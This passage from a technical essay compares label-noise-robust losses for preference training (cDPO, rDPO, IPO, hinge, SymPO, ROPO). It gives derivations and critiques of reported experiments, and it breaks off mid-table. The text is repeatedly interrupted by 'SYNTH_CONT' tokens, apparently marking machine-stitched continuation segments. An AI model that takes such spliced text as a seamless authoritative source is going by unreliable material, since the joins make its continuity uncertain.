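The smoothed weight has the same form with q fixed at 1 − ε. Under the mixture loss, q is only 0.14 at a margin of −4, so the label has little influence. The mixture weight peaks at 0.5 at a margin of −1.10 and shrinks as the margin becomes more negative. In the continuous approximation used earlier, a free margin takes about 13 units of time to rise from −4 to 0 under the mixture loss and 5 under the plain loss. Starting from −8, it takes 384 units under the mixture loss and 9 under the plain loss.

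Discounting a label that contradicts the model helps only if the model is right. A correct label on a pair that the model confidently misranks gets the same weight of 0.124, so an early mistake can be hard to undo. In DPO every margin starts at 0, where the mixture weight is 0.4 for every pair, so the labels can shape the scores before the loss discounts any of them.

rDPO gives the misclick more weight than the plain loss does, because it adds ε / (1 − 2ε) = 0.125 to the weight of every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this. Updates from flipped labels are more aggressive in the wrong direction, but updates from correct labels are more aggressive too, and correct labels are in the majority.

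At a margin of 4, only the smoothed loss lowers the margin. The other three losses have no finite best margin for a pair with one label. The mixture loss levels off at 0.105, but the rDPO loss has no lower limit because its weight never falls below 0.125. A free margin reaches 10 in about 64 units of time under rDPO, compared with about 22,000 under the plain loss.

*PORT* (Zhu et al.) describes cDPO as applying "uniform shrinkage to the entire objective". This is accurate within a pair, where all the tokens of both responses share one gradient weight, but not across pairs, because smoothing subtracts the same amount from every pair's weight instead of scaling all the weights by the same factor.

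### Smoothing applies the noise twice

Flipped labels already smooth the plain loss. With probability 1 − η the dataset records the careful annotator's choice and the loss is loss(Δ). With probability η it records the reverse and the loss is loss(−Δ), which equals loss(Δ) + Δ. The average is

(1 − η) · loss(Δ) + η · loss(−Δ) = loss(Δ) + ηΔ

When labels are flipped at rate η, the expected loss without smoothing equals the smoothed loss on clean labels with ε = η. Zhu and colleagues call the resulting error in the gradient the gradient bias. For DPO, it equals η times the gradient of the margin. Smoothing the flipped labels increases this bias. With η and ε both at 0.1, the total is 0.18 times the gradient of the margin, the same as training without smoothing on labels with an 18% flip rate.

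Suppose careful annotators prefer the Rayleigh answer 90% of the time, and the dataset contains an unlimited number of labels for the pair, 10% of them flipped. The recorded labels favor the Rayleigh answer

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the time. The plain loss fits this share and learns a margin of log(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52. The smoothed loss has an average target of 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756, so it learns 1.13. The correct margin is log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, and both corrections recover it. The mixture loss is lowest when its predicted share of recorded labels is 0.82, and that requires σ(Δ) = 0.9. For rDPO, the average push on the margin is

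0.82 · (1 − σ(Δ) + 0.125) − 0.18 · (σ(Δ) + 0.125) = 0.9 − σ(Δ)

which is also zero at 0.9.

The distortion grows with the strength of the preference:

| True preference | Correct margin | Plain loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.13 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.47 |

In every row the better response still scores higher, and stronger preferences still get larger margins. Lukasik and colleagues prove more generally that smoothing never changes which class is most probable, whatever the number of classes. So with enough labels, and if each pair can take any margin, a developer who needs only the winner of each comparison loses nothing by smoothing. The guarantee doesn't cover responses that share scores or features, as the earlier example with four responses showed.

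A developer who trains a policy also needs the sizes of the differences. In DPO with β at 0.1, the correct log-ratio difference for the 90% preference is 22 nats, but the plain loss is minimized at 15 and the smoothed loss at 11.

### Why the rDPO loss is unbiased

Write c for ε / (1 − 2ε), so that the rDPO loss is loss(Δ) − cΔ for a correct label and loss(−Δ) + cΔ for a flipped one. Averaging over flips with probability ε gives

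(1 − ε) · [loss(Δ) − cΔ] + ε · [loss(−Δ) + cΔ] = loss(Δ) + εΔ − (1 − 2ε) · cΔ = loss(Δ)

The first equality uses loss(−Δ) = loss(Δ) + Δ, and the second holds because (1 − 2ε) · c = ε. The average over random flips therefore equals the plain loss on the clean label. At a margin of 4 with ε at 0.1, the rDPO loss is −0.482 for the 90% of labels that are correct and 4.518 for the 10% that are flipped, and the average is 0.018. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same construction works for a separate reward model and for other losses, including the squared loss of IPO.

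Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both the smoothed loss and the mixture loss as biased, and it is true that neither averages to the clean loss. But a biased loss can still have its minimum in the right place, and the mixture loss does, as the example with unlimited labels shows. Lukasik and colleagues make the same distinction for forward correction. The criticism matters in practice only for smoothing, which moves the minimum from 2.20 to 1.13.

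The rDPO loss is unbiased but less precise than the plain loss, because it increases the influence of each label. At a margin of 4 with ε at 0.1, a flip changes the plain loss by 4, the rDPO loss by 5 and the smoothed loss by 3.2. In general, rDPO multiplies the influence of each label by 1 / (1 − 2ε), which is 5 when ε is 0.4, and smoothing multiplies it by 1 − 2ε.

### The error bound and its assumptions

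Chowdhury and colleagues also prove how close rDPO gets to the ideal policy. In the simplest case, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones is at most

C / [γβ(1 − 2η)] · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of pairs, d the number of parameters, C a constant, and γ the smallest slope of the logistic function over the permitted margins. The distance gives more weight to directions in which the training pairs vary a lot.

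The bound holds in this form only if true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and every label flips with the same known probability. The policy's log-probabilities must be a linear function of fixed features, up to rescaling, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. The parameters and features must be bounded, and the pairs must vary in every direction of the feature space. To turn the result into a bound on the policy's reward, the paper also assumes that the starting model's responses cover the feature space. For a neural network trained in full, the bound has an extra term that doesn't vanish as the amount of data grows.

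The factor 1 / (1 − 2η) is 1.25 for a flip rate of 0.1, 2 for 0.25 and 5 for 0.4. Since the error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, reaching a given accuracy takes about 1.6, 4 and 25 times as many pairs as with clean labels. The factor 1/γ can be much larger. It is 57 if the permitted margins go up to 4, and about 22,000 if they go up to 10.

The paper compares rDPO on noisy labels with plain DPO on clean ones, so it doesn't show how much rDPO gains over plain DPO on the same noisy labels. Im and Li found that, at least in early training, the number of pairs needed grows with the same factor, 1 / (1 − 2η)², when the labels aren't corrected. The factor probably reflects the information that flips destroy, which no loss function can restore.

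The theorem doesn't cover cDPO either. Later work sometimes groups cDPO with rDPO as a robust method, but this paper doesn't support a robustness guarantee for cDPO, since its theory shows only that cDPO is biased. We can prove that smoothing preserves the ranking under uniform flips when data are unlimited and each pair can take any margin, but the plain loss also does so under those conditions.

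### When the flip rate is wrong

In practice nobody knows the flip rate, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. Overestimating the rate does more harm than underestimating it. The table varies ε, the value that the developer puts into the loss, for the earlier pair with a true preference of 90%, a true flip rate of 0.1 and unlimited labels.

| Value in the loss | Margin with smoothing | Margin with the mixture or rDPO loss |
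|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.96 | 3.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | no finite margin |

With ε at 0.2, the corrections assume that 20% of labels flip, so even a unanimous preference would appear in only 80% of the labels. The actual share is 82%, which no finite margin can produce under that assumption. Smoothing gives a finite margin at any ε below 0.5.

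The same thing can happen when the average flip rate is accurate but some pairs are easier to judge than others. Take the request for a singer's home address in Anthropic's data, and suppose that 95% of careful annotators prefer the refusal and none misreads the pair. Correcting for 10% flips then adjusts for mistakes that nobody made and pushes the margin towards infinity, although the right value is 2.94. This may be harmless or even welcome for a refusal, but it is less welcome when the annotators agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, since the correction then amplifies that bias.

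### One label per pair

The corrections work best with unlimited labels. With ten labels for the sky pair, neither the mixture loss nor rDPO has a finite best margin when nine or more labels favor the same answer. In the example above, nine or more favor the Rayleigh answer 44% of the time. With a hundred labels, the threshold is 90, and the Rayleigh answer reaches it 2% of the time.

Suppose each pair has a single label, as is usual, and a large network fits each label separately. A careful annotator who then compares the same two responses again agrees with the recorded label 75.6% of the time. With smoothing at 0.1, every margin stops at 2.20, and the average plain loss on the fresh comparisons is 0.64, slightly better than the 0.693 of a model that scores all responses equally. Under the other losses, the margins keep growing, and once they reach 10, the loss on fresh comparisons is 2.44.

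At that point the rDPO training loss is −1.25. The proof of unbiasedness holds for scores fixed before the labels are drawn, but training chooses scores to lower the loss on those labels, and it can do so by fitting the flips. The error bound avoids this problem by keeping the parameters bounded, and it is useful only when there are far more pairs than parameters. A language model has billions of parameters and a preference dataset has perhaps a few hundred thousand pairs, so the bound offers little protection if training goes on long enough to memorise the labels.

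### Smoothing under label noise in image classifiers

Lukasik and colleagues found that smoothing helped with label noise, although they had expected from the theory that it might make the problem worse. They replaced 20% of the training labels in three image datasets with random ones and measured accuracy on test images with correct labels. The table shows the results for a small network (ResNet-32) on datasets with 10 and 100 classes. Smoothing and both corrections used the same setting of 0.1, about half of what the theory of loss correction recommends for this noise.

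| Training loss | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 80.4% | 57.1% |
| Smoothing | 84.0% | 60.7% |
| Forward correction (mixture) | 80.8% | 61.3% |
| Backward correction (as in rDPO) | 77.2% | 53.9% |

Backward correction, the only unbiased method of the four, did worst, though it overtook plain cross-entropy at larger settings. At high settings, forward and backward correction generally gave the best results. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, forward correction reached 73.4% at its best setting, smoothing 71.6% and plain training 70.9%. The experiments show that smoothing helps under label noise, but not that it beats a well-tuned correction.

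Smoothing helped partly by reducing how much the network memorised wrong labels. On the mislabeled training images of the 100-class dataset, the plain network predicted the wrong recorded label 17.9% of the time and the true label 39.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% and 53.0% with smoothing at 0.2. Backward correction also made the networks overconfident. The average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy on test images was 0.11 with plain training and 0.21 with backward correction at 0.1. Smoothing at 0.1 left the gap almost the same as with plain training.

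Their explanation is that smoothing acts as shrinkage, a penalty that pulls a model's weights towards zero. For preference pairs we can see this by splitting each loss into two parts:

½ · [loss(Δ) + loss(−Δ)] − ½ · kΔ

The first part doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose, and it is lowest when the scores are equal. (The symmetric losses in the next section are the ones where this part is constant.) The second part rewards scoring the chosen response higher than the other. Its strength k is 1 for the plain loss, 1 − 2ε for smoothing and 1 / (1 − 2ε) for rDPO, or 1, 0.8 and 1.25 when ε is 0.1. Smoothing therefore gives each label less weight than the plain loss does. rDPO gives it more, to make up for the correct labels that flipped ones cancel on average. With little data per pair, the labels don't cancel this way, and a smaller weight is safer.

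It is less clear that shrinkage improves the ranking of responses. Lukasik and colleagues illustrate shrinkage with two clusters of points separated by a straight boundary. When they flipped 5% of the labels in one cluster, the boundary moved towards that cluster, and smoothing moved it back. Preference pairs have no fixed classes of this kind, because swapping the two responses swaps the class. In their other illustration, a linear model with a squared loss, smoothing multiplies all the weights by the same constant when the data are centered on zero. Preference pairs are centered in the relevant sense, since each can be entered in either order, so smoothing would not change the ranking of responses in such a model.

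Any gain in ranking must therefore come from the curved shape of the logistic loss or from reduced memorising. The image networks trained for 64,000 steps with 128 images each, or more than 160 passes through the data. Reward models train for far fewer passes, so they have much less opportunity to memorise and may gain less from smoothing.

### Negative smoothing

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, replied that the benefit disappears when labels are very noisy. They allow the smoothing value to be negative, which gives the recorded label a target above 1 and the opposite label a target below 0. In the terms used here, if ε* is the smoothing value that would work best on clean labels, the best value under a flip rate η is

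(ε* − η) / (1 − 2η)

With ε* at 0.2 and a flip rate of 0.1, the formula gives a smoothing value of 0.125, so some smoothing still helps, though the flips already provide part of it. At a flip rate of 0.2 the value is 0, and at 0.3 it is −0.25. If the model would require no smoothing on clean labels, the value is −η / (1 − 2η). Adding that multiple of the margin to the plain loss gives exactly the rDPO loss, so rDPO is label smoothing with a negative smoothing value.

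Smoothing helps to the extent that the model is overconfident for reasons other than noise, and uniform flips reduce the amount of smoothing it needs. This explains much of the disagreement between the two camps. On several small datasets with artificial noise, Wei and colleagues found that zero or positive smoothing values did best at low flip rates, and negative values became more competitive as the rate rose.

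The formula has the same weakness as the unbiasedness proof, since it averages over all the flips that might have happened. Wei and colleagues recognise that with limited data, negative smoothing can make a network confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones. They recommend starting with ordinary cross-entropy and switching to a negative smoothing value later, because networks tend to learn the clean and easy examples first. They argue that by then the network is more likely to strengthen patterns learned from correct labels than to fit the wrong labels. A preference run that ends after one or two epochs leaves little time for this second stage.

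## Other losses that limit large margins or suspect pairs

Label smoothing gives each margin a finite target but barely reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns very low probability. IPO and the hinge loss also limit large margins. Symmetric losses and ROPO reduce the influence of such labels, but most of them don't limit large margins.

### How DPO's optimum can ignore the KL penalty

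Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that β may have no effect at DPO's optimum, even though a large β is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model.

If every annotator prefers the Rayleigh answer to the vague one, the best margin Δ is infinite. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by e^(Δ/β), which is then also infinite, so the vague answer gets a probability of 0 however large the penalty strength β is.

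This can happen even when the true preference isn't unanimous. If 80% of annotators prefer the Rayleigh answer, three labels will all favor it 51% of the time, and a single label always looks unanimous.

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, both DPO and reinforcement learning maximise the average log-odds of being preferred, minus the KL penalty. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.73 adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.996. Since the log-odds have no upper limit, they can outweigh any fixed penalty.

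They argue that a separate reward model is less affected because its training never reaches the infinite scores. The policy then trains against finite scores, so β keeps its effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. But their argument applies to the optimum, and β still matters in a DPO run that stops well before reaching it.

### IPO: a squared loss with a nearer target

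Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself. A response's score is then its chance of beating a randomly drawn response, which can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

If a random draw gives each sky answer half the time, the Rayleigh answer beats it with probability ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 3/4, and the vague answer with probability 1/4. The scores differ by 1/2, and dividing by β gives the best log-ratio difference. On preference pairs, with D again as the log-ratio difference, IPO therefore minimises

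IPO loss = (D − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target is 5 nats, compared with about 22 for cDPO with ε = 0.1. IPO's target for the margin βD is 1/2 at every β, which the smoothed loss would reach only with ε = 0.38. IPO would need a β of about 0.023 to have the 22-nat target. Comparing the two methods at the same β therefore compares very different targets as well as different loss shapes.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. In one, the dataset compared each pair of three options once, and the results ranked them in a clear order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the winner at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. The policy that minimizes the IPO loss on these data gives the three options probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at β = 0.1.

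Both IPO and cDPO pull back a margin that overshoots its target. Because the two losses have different scales, the fairest comparison is between each loss's pull and its own push at a margin of 0. IPO's pull grows in proportion to the distance from the target, so at twice the target it is as strong as the initial push. With ε at 0.1, cDPO's push starts with a weight of 0.4, and its pull never exceeds 0.1, a quarter of the initial push.

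IPO also reacts more strongly than the smoothed loss to a wrong label. At a margin of −4, IPO's gradient is nine times as large as at 0, while the smoothed loss's gradient is 2.2 times as large. Margins this large should be rare under IPO, though, because its targets keep most margins small.

Uniform flips have a simple effect on IPO. With t for the target 1/(2β), the average loss under a flip rate η is

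(1 − η) · (D − t)² + η · (D + t)² = [D − (1 − 2η) · t]² + constant

The flips therefore act exactly like a larger β. At a flip rate of 0.1, a β of 0.1 works like 0.125. Liang and colleagues prove that IPO isn't noise-tolerant, because flips move its target, but a developer who knows the flip rate can restore the target by lowering β. Changing β can't undo the flips under the smoothed loss, because they compress large margins more than small ones.

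### The hinge loss

SLiC, a method that calibrates how likely a model is to produce each response, uses a hinge loss, which in terms of the margin Δ is max(0, 1 − Δ). Its gradient weight is 1 when the margin is below 1 and 0 when it is above. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 corresponds to 10 nats.

The hinge loss stops raising a pair's margin at the threshold but never lowers a margin that has passed it. If updates for similar pairs raise the margin to 4, the pair's own loss stays at 0, so it doesn't bring the margin back down. The best margin also doesn't depend on the strength of the preference. It is exactly 1 whether three of four annotators pick the Rayleigh answer or 99 of 100 do.

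### Symmetric losses

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) equals a constant K at every margin Δ. The sigmoid loss, σ(−Δ), which is the model's probability for the opposite choice, is symmetric because σ(−Δ) + σ(Δ) is always 1. The plain loss isn't symmetric, because the two values add up to 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 4.04 at a margin of 4.

With a symmetric loss, the average under a flip rate η is

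(1 − η) · ℓ(Δ) + η · ℓ(−Δ) = (1 − η) · ℓ(Δ) + η · [K − ℓ(Δ)]

= (1 − 2η) · ℓ(Δ) + ηK

If η is below 1/2, the flips only multiply the clean loss by a positive number and add a constant. The same scores therefore minimise the loss with or without flips, and the developer doesn't need to know η. This holds even when the network can't give every pair its ideal margin.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues apply symmetric losses to DPO's margin in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) and call the method SymPO. They prove that the minimiser ranks all responses by true reward, assuming that the majority prefers the response with the higher reward and that every possible pair can appear in the data. A policy trained on scores that rank responses this way has a higher average reward than the reference model.

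The guarantee holds only with unlimited data and label flips that don't depend on the content of the responses. It also compares the policy only with the reference model, not with a policy trained by DPO. Under the same conditions, training with the plain loss also ranks the responses correctly.

Symmetric losses discard the strength of each preference. Liang and colleagues show that under the sigmoid loss, the best predicted probability is 1 for whichever response the majority prefers. If a response gets three votes out of four, the best margin is infinite under the sigmoid loss but finite under the plain and smoothed losses. The objection to DPO's optimum therefore applies to the sigmoid loss even when votes are split.

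Nishimori and colleagues also claim that their result covers annotators who favor one model's responses, such as GPT-4's over GPT-3's. They treat these lopsided errors as uniform flips at the average rate, because swapping the two responses reverses the label. This works for annotators who favor whichever response they see first, if the order is random. It doesn't work for a bias towards GPT-4, because that bias follows GPT-4's response when the two are swapped.

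Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 40% of pairs, and annotators always label those pairs correctly but reverse the labels on 40% of the others. GPT-4 then wins 40% + 60% × 40% = 64% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model that can only detect GPT-4's style will score GPT-4's responses higher under a symmetric loss, although it would score them lower if the labels were clean.

### ROPO: weaken, filter and replace

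Liang and colleagues combine the plain loss with the sigmoid loss and give the sigmoid loss α times as much weight. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient weight is

σ(−Δ) · [1 + α · σ(Δ)]

With α at 14, as in their main experiments, the weight at a margin of −4 is 31% of its value at 0, compared with 7% for the sigmoid loss alone. They keep some of the plain loss partly because it gives less extreme probabilities, which might protect minority preferences.

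ROPO alternates training with a filtering step that removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To keep the prompts from the removed pairs, it has the model generate three new responses to each. It then forms six candidate pairs, each ranking one of the original responses above a new one, and adds the candidate with the lowest loss. This can introduce new errors, because a new response may be better than the original rejected one. The lowest-loss candidate also fits the model's existing preferences best, so training on it may change the model little.

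The sigmoid loss and the plain loss both fall steadily as the margin rises, so for any given model they sort the pairs in the same order and the filter removes the same ones. Liang and colleagues argue that the sigmoid loss identifies flipped labels better, but any such advantage must come from training. In their summarisation experiment with Llama-2-7B, 60% of the highest-loss fifth of pairs had flipped labels after training with ROPO, compared with about 34% after DPO.

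*RE-PO* also reweights pairs, but uses an estimate of the probability that each label is correct, much as the mixture loss does.

### Results against label smoothing

Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset, and separately on 20,000 from UltraFeedback Binarized (UFB), whose labels come from GPT-4's scores. They flipped up to 40% of the labels and set ε to the true flip rate for both cDPO and rDPO. GPT-4o-mini then compared each model's responses to 1,024 prompts with reference responses. The table gives the percentage of each model's responses that GPT-4o-mini preferred.

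| Method | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flips | UFB, no flips | UFB, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss, without filtering | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| SymPO, ramp loss | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The ramp loss is another symmetric loss. It falls in a straight line between margins of −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere.

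The sigmoid loss beat cDPO at every flip rate on both datasets, by up to 7.4 points. But it also led by 1.5 and 3.1 points without added flips, where ε was 0 and cDPO was the same as plain DPO. Part of its advantage may therefore be unrelated to the added noise.

Setting ε to the flip rate also puts cDPO at a disadvantage, because smoothing adds to the effect of the flips. With both at 0.4, the margin that minimizes the loss is only 0.08, even with unlimited labels on a pair where all careful annotators agree. A smaller ε might have done better. The significance tests cover ten rounds of generating responses, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), claims only "competitive or higher performance" compared with other robust methods when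 noise is high.

In another experiment, they trained small networks for 100 epochs to pick the larger of two handwritten digits. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 68.8% with the sigmoid loss, 58.3% with the plain loss and 57.6% with the hinge loss. They did not test smoothing in this experiment.

Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets and used GPT-4 as the judge. ROPO beat cDPO in all 18 comparisons. For example, with 40% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback had a win rate of 87.7% with ROPO and 58.9% with cDPO.

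The size of this gap is hard to trust. The appendix swaps the two weights in the cDPO loss and derives a negative target margin from the swapped formula. If the code did the same, the cDPO runs trained the models to prefer the rejected responses. Nishimori and colleagues print the same swapped formula, but in their paper it is probably a misprint. With ε at 0, that formula would have reversed every label, yet cDPO still matched DPO.

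In Liang and colleagues' results with 40% of labels flipped, IPO beat plain DPO in three of the six combinations of model and dataset and lost in the other three. It had the same record against cDPO, but plain DPO is the safer baseline because of the doubt about the cDPO runs.

They also tested ROPO's parts separately with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback:

| Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
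|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Loss, filtering and new pairs | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of ROPO, but when 40% of the labels were flipped, the loss added 3.7 points and filtering added 1.7. With 805 test prompts, differences of a point or two could be due to chance. In the 2025 conference version, they add four noise settings that they describe as practical, and report that ROPO beat all the baselines in those too.

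### Hard pairs with correct labels

Like the mixture loss, the sigmoid loss and ROPO weaken the effect of correct labels on pairs that the model misranks. Suppose most pairs favor detailed, compliant answers and only a few favor refusals. Early training on the common pairs might push the margin of a correctly labeled refusal pair to −4. In the continuous approximation used earlier, the sigmoid loss, with its learning rate doubled to match the plain loss's initial push, takes about 31 units of time to bring a free margin back to 0, compared with 5 for the plain loss. The ramp loss has no slope at −4, so the margin recovers only if updates for other pairs raise it.

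Filtering removes suspect pairs altogether. In the summarisation experiment, about 40% of the highest-loss fifth, or 8% of the whole dataset, had labels that nobody had flipped. Some of these labels were probably wrong already, but others may have been correct labels on hard pairs, or preferences that most annotators don't share. Liang and colleagues warn that removing more than 20% could discard a lot of good data, and they list removing a fixed share as a limitation when the noise rate is unknown. Average win rates wouldn't reveal the damage if it were confined to a few rare kinds of prompt.

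### The losses side by side

The table describes a pair with one label, using ε = 0.1 and α = 14. The losses differ in scale, so the last column divides each loss's weight at a margin of −4 by its weight at 0.

| Loss | Finite best margin? | Pulls back an overshoot? | Relative pull on a confidently rejected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (DPO) | No | No | 2.0 |
| Smoothed (cDPO) | Yes, 2.20 | Yes, weakly | 2.2 |
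| Mixture | No | No | 0.31 |
| rDPO | No | No | 1.8 |
| IPO | Yes, 0.5 | Yes, more strongly with distance | 9 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | Any margin of 1 or more | No | 1 |
| Sigmoid (SymPO) | No | No | 0.07 |
| Ramp (SymPO) | Any margin of 1 or more | No | 0 |
| ROPO, before filtering | No | No | 0.31 |

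## Experiments with one smoothing value for all pairs

### What injected noise costs DPO

As a remedy for wrong labels, smoothing can at most reverse the drop in performance that those labels cause under the plain loss. Gao and colleagues measured this drop for DPO. They fine-tuned a T5 language model with 770 million parameters on either Reddit summaries or Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, had it write eight responses to each prompt, and grouped these into four pairs. They labeled the pairs using scores from a reward model with 11 billion parameters, which they treated as the true preference. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained with DPO, and used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's response beat the starting model's.

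The claim that 10 points more noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30% comes from this experiment. The 30 is the worst case and is in percentage points; a 30-point fall to just under 50% is a relative loss of nearly 40%. Adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The win rate was still above 50% with 45% noise and dropped below 50% only when the labels were random.

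The steep drop at the end is unsurprising because the share of the label signal left after flipping is 1 − 2η, where η is the flip rate. Raising the flip rate from 20% to 30% removes a third of the remaining signal, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of it.

Smoothing is hard to test at realistic flip rates because the possible gain is small. If 20% of the labels are wrong, undoing half the harm would raise the win rate by less than 10 points, which many comparisons can't measure reliably. Flipping 40% of the labels makes differences easier to see, but few real datasets are that noisy.

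Gao and colleagues tested two other ways to restrain the model, but not smoothing. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help and sometimes hurt. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly hurt. If smoothing helped DPO only by keeping the policy closer to the reference model, we would expect a larger β to help too.

They also found that uniform flips, Bradley-Terry randomness and Gaussian errors did similar harm at the same noise rate. But dropping the pairs whose true scores were close together helped only against the last two, not against uniform flips, which affect clear and unclear pairs equally often. A test with uniform flips is therefore weak evidence of whether a remedy helps with near-ties.

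### Soft labels for a simulated robot

Lee and colleagues tested smoothing in an appendix to B-Pref, on a simulated robot that learns to walk. Their algorithm, PEBBLE, repeatedly asks a simulated annotator to compare short clips, fits a reward model to the answers, and trains the robot on the predicted rewards. It asked 500 questions in total. The annotator picked the clip with the higher true reward but reversed 10% of its answers. (The appendix lists the error rate as 0, presumably a misprint, since this annotator would then be the same as the error-free one.)

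The researchers replaced the targets of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, a smoothing value of 0.05, and compared the robot's true reward over five runs. They call the gains "marginal" and conclude that smoothing wasn't effective against corrupted labels. They show only learning curves, for one task and one smoothing value.

The reward model's outputs were bounded, but the bound was loose enough for smoothing to have an effect. Each clip has 50 steps, and the predicted reward for each step lies between −1 and 1, so the margin between two clips could reach 100. The target margin of 2.94 corresponds to an average difference of only 0.06 per step.

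Lee and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues for the soft label, but Christiano and colleagues used a mixture loss, which gives much less weight to labels that the model confidently rejects. The marginal gains are therefore evidence about smoothing but not about the mixture loss.

### Film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews with a positive sentiment. Each prompt was the first 20 tokens of an IMDb review. A fine-tuned copy of the model wrote four continuations per prompt, which gave six pairs. They used a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 of these pairs, after flipping each label with probability 0.4.

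The table gives the average score of the reviews that each model wrote. I calculated the second column from the formula for each loss, assuming unlimited labels, 40% of them flipped, and ε = 0.4 for cDPO and rDPO.

| Loss | Best margin | 200 steps | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | none finite | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
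| cDPO | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | none finite | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

After 1,000 steps, cDPO scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.88 for plain DPO. The standard deviations, 0.37 for cDPO and 0.32 for DPO, measure the spread between individual reviews, so their size doesn't mean the 0.05 gap is unimportant. They are close to the 0.38 and 0.32 that these averages would give if every review scored either 0 or 1. The classifier evidently rated almost every review as clearly positive or clearly negative, and about 17% of cDPO's reviews and 12% of DPO's were negative.

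Whether the gap could be due to chance depends on the number of reviews. With 100 reviews per model, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05, as large as the gap. With 1,000, the standard error would be about 0.015. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs, which may be large. Plain DPO's score fell from 0.93 to 0.72 and then rose to 0.88 within a single run, and at 400 steps cDPO was ahead by 0.10.

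The final scores follow the order of the best margins almost exactly. cDPO and IPO have the smallest best margins and the lowest scores, DPO and the hinge loss come next, and rDPO is at the top. This suggests the experiment mostly measured how far each loss moves the policy. The task rewards large moves because the classifier's score is the only measure of success, and the table does not account for the policy's drift from the reference model.

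The task also suits rDPO unusually well. The flips are uniform, their rate is known, and the filter removed near-ties, so the correct preference in every pair is certain and no margin in its favour is too large. Training lasted 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data, which left little time to memorise flipped labels.

### The same data with a separate reward model

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained separate reward models on the flipped labels and then trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In this setup, smoothing raised the average score from 0.78 with the plain loss to 0.87. The rDPO correction raised it to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for clean labels.

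The results may differ because the target margin in DPO applies to the policy itself, so a smaller target means a smaller change in behavior. A reward model with small margins can still rank reviews correctly, and PPO can keep raising the probability of the better ones until the KL penalty stops it.

The strength of the KL penalty can't explain why the smoothed and rDPO runs both beat the plain run, unless the PPO code rescaled the scores. Smaller score differences strengthen the penalty relative to the reward, which could have protected the smoothed run from overoptimisation. But the rDPO loss leads to larger differences than the plain loss does, and its reward model gave the best result of the three.

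### Anthropic's data with ε = 0.1

Chowdhury and colleagues used Anthropic's HH dataset for a test without artificial flips. A language model compared each trained model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. The table gives the percentage improvement in win rate over the starting model.

| Model | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
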